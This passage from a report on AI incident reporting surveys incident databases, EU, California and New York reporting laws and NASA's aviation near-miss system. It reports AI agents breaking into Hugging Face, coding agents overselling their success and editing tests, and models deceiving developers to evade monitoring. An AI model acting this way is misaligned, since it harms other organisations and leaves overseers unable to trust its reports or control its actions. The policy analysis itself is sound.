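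*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, which excludes harm that builds up over months. Secret use of AI at school or work also rarely appears in the databases, though it is probably very common. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from all three collections and reached a similar conclusion about emotional dependence and subtle persuasion. Every case came from a journalist, a regulator, a platform or someone involved in a lawsuit, and none came from a child.

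Trends are also hard to interpret. More incidents are reported as public interest in AI grows, but journalists may cover a type of failure less once it becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) therefore combined the AI Incident Database with company disclosures, child-safety reports, complaints to online platforms and lawsuits. Each source has its own bias. For example, a company that invests in detection will find more misuse, and the number of lawsuits depends partly on how lawyers respond to AI.

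*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks companies had disclosed to US investors. The comparison can reveal a risk that the news covered and a company left out, but not a harm that both the news and the company missed. Independent estimates of how often AI fails would be more useful, and Zhang's study of coding agents provides one. At the higher of its two rates, a company running 10,000 agent sessions a week would have more than 1,901 cases of severe overselling within 11 weeks. Most of those cases would do far less damage than a typical database entry, but nobody could learn from the databases how common they were.

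The databases are also too small for the methods that drug regulators use. *Advancing Trustworthy AI* counted 20 incidents for OpenAI. If one kind of failure made up 5% of other companies' incidents, OpenAI would need at least three cases among its 20 to meet Evans's minimum. A failure that rarely makes the news would almost never reach three cases.

### What companies must report by law

Laws requiring companies to report incidents could fill some of the gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the European Union had such rules for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own.

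The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

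California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) describes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury
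- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definitions, according to the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

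| | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases | National authorities | No general duty to publish | Originally due in August 2026 |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish | In force |
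| California | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summary, first due January 1, 2027 | In force |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing most of the rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027, which made the start of the Article 73 duty less certain. Both American states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's office has already opened registration for developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

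Neither state will let the public request individual reports. CalMatters (2025) reports that even legislators may receive versions with companies' trade secrets removed. Until California publishes its first summary, outsiders won't know how many reports its office has received, if any.

### Harms below the thresholds

In the best-known AI incident of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the law does not cover every successful attack on another company. OpenAI did disclose the attack to the EU's AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that EU law required OpenAI to report it but might not require reports of similar attacks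 in future.

OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing when they could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state published its own proposals, which include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If these changes become law, they will probably bring in more reports of dramatic incidents like the Hugging Face attack before they bring in reports of quiet ones.

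Quiet harms can be very large and still fall outside the American laws. Suppose an AI financial adviser makes a small mistake that costs 20 million people $100 each. The total is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but it comes from millions of separate conversations rather than a single incident. Even if a court treated them as one incident, the harm would still fall outside the laws because the adviser did not help to make a weapon, commit a crime or escape anyone's control.

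EU thresholds are much lower, since one death or serious injury is enough. They still exclude minor harms, even to a million people, unless those harms breach fundamental rights. The edited test might count as such a breach because it exposed private accounts. But a coding agent is not usually a high-risk system, and the developer of the underlying model may never hear about the fault.

Near misses are mostly excluded too. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that EU law defines a serious incident as harm that has happened, although the rest of the Act is based on risk. California's fourth category is an exception, because a model can deceive its developer without hurting anyone. But it covers something close to scheming, so an agent that exaggerates its success would rarely qualify.

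High thresholds have the advantage that officials can read what they receive. California's office must review every report from a developer, which it could not do if it received thousands a day, as FinCEN does. Penalties could still lead companies to report too much, as they have with banks. The compliance guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* already advises that over-reporting is generally safer than reporting late. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California has to make early.

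A low reporting threshold would not help with incidents that companies fail to notice. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that every reporting duty starts when the company learns of the incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its four incidents.

### Pilots' reports of minor events

American aviation has an official system for collecting reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to approach the airport allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

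The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to collect reports of events like United's. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything that seemed unsafe, even if it caused no harm. NASA runs the system because pilots did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

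The system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Two analysts, usually retired pilots, controllers or other aviation specialists, screen each one within about three working days. They look for hazards that need an immediate alert, combine reports about the same event, and choose which ones to analyse in full. If each reading took ten minutes, screening would take about 640 hours a week, the work of some 17 people.

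AI companies would struggle to copy this system for flags from automated monitors. Anthropic's monitors raise about as many flags in a week as NASA receives reports in a year. But NASA's reports are already usefully filtered, because a trained person saw something and thought it worth describing. Engineers and customers who use AI agents could file similar reports, which might include failures that monitors don't recognise. *A Closer Look* mentions a confidential collection of AI incidents at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The collection could include cases that never reach the news.

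Engineers would need a reason to take part. A pilot who reports a mistake may keep their licence, but an engineer who reports an agent's mistake gains little and could embarrass their employer. Companies also have reason to be careful about reporting. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, which the company had disclosed itself. The aviation waiver excludes accidents, and if an AI version similarly excluded attacks that harm other organisations, it would not have protected OpenAI. It could still protect someone who reports that an agent edited a test and that a colleague noticed before any customer was affected.

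Even a good reporting system would not show how common failures are. NASA warns that its reports are voluntary, so their number gives only a minimum for how often something happens. Fifty reports of agents editing tests would justify an investigation, but estimating the rate would still require a random sample of agents' work.
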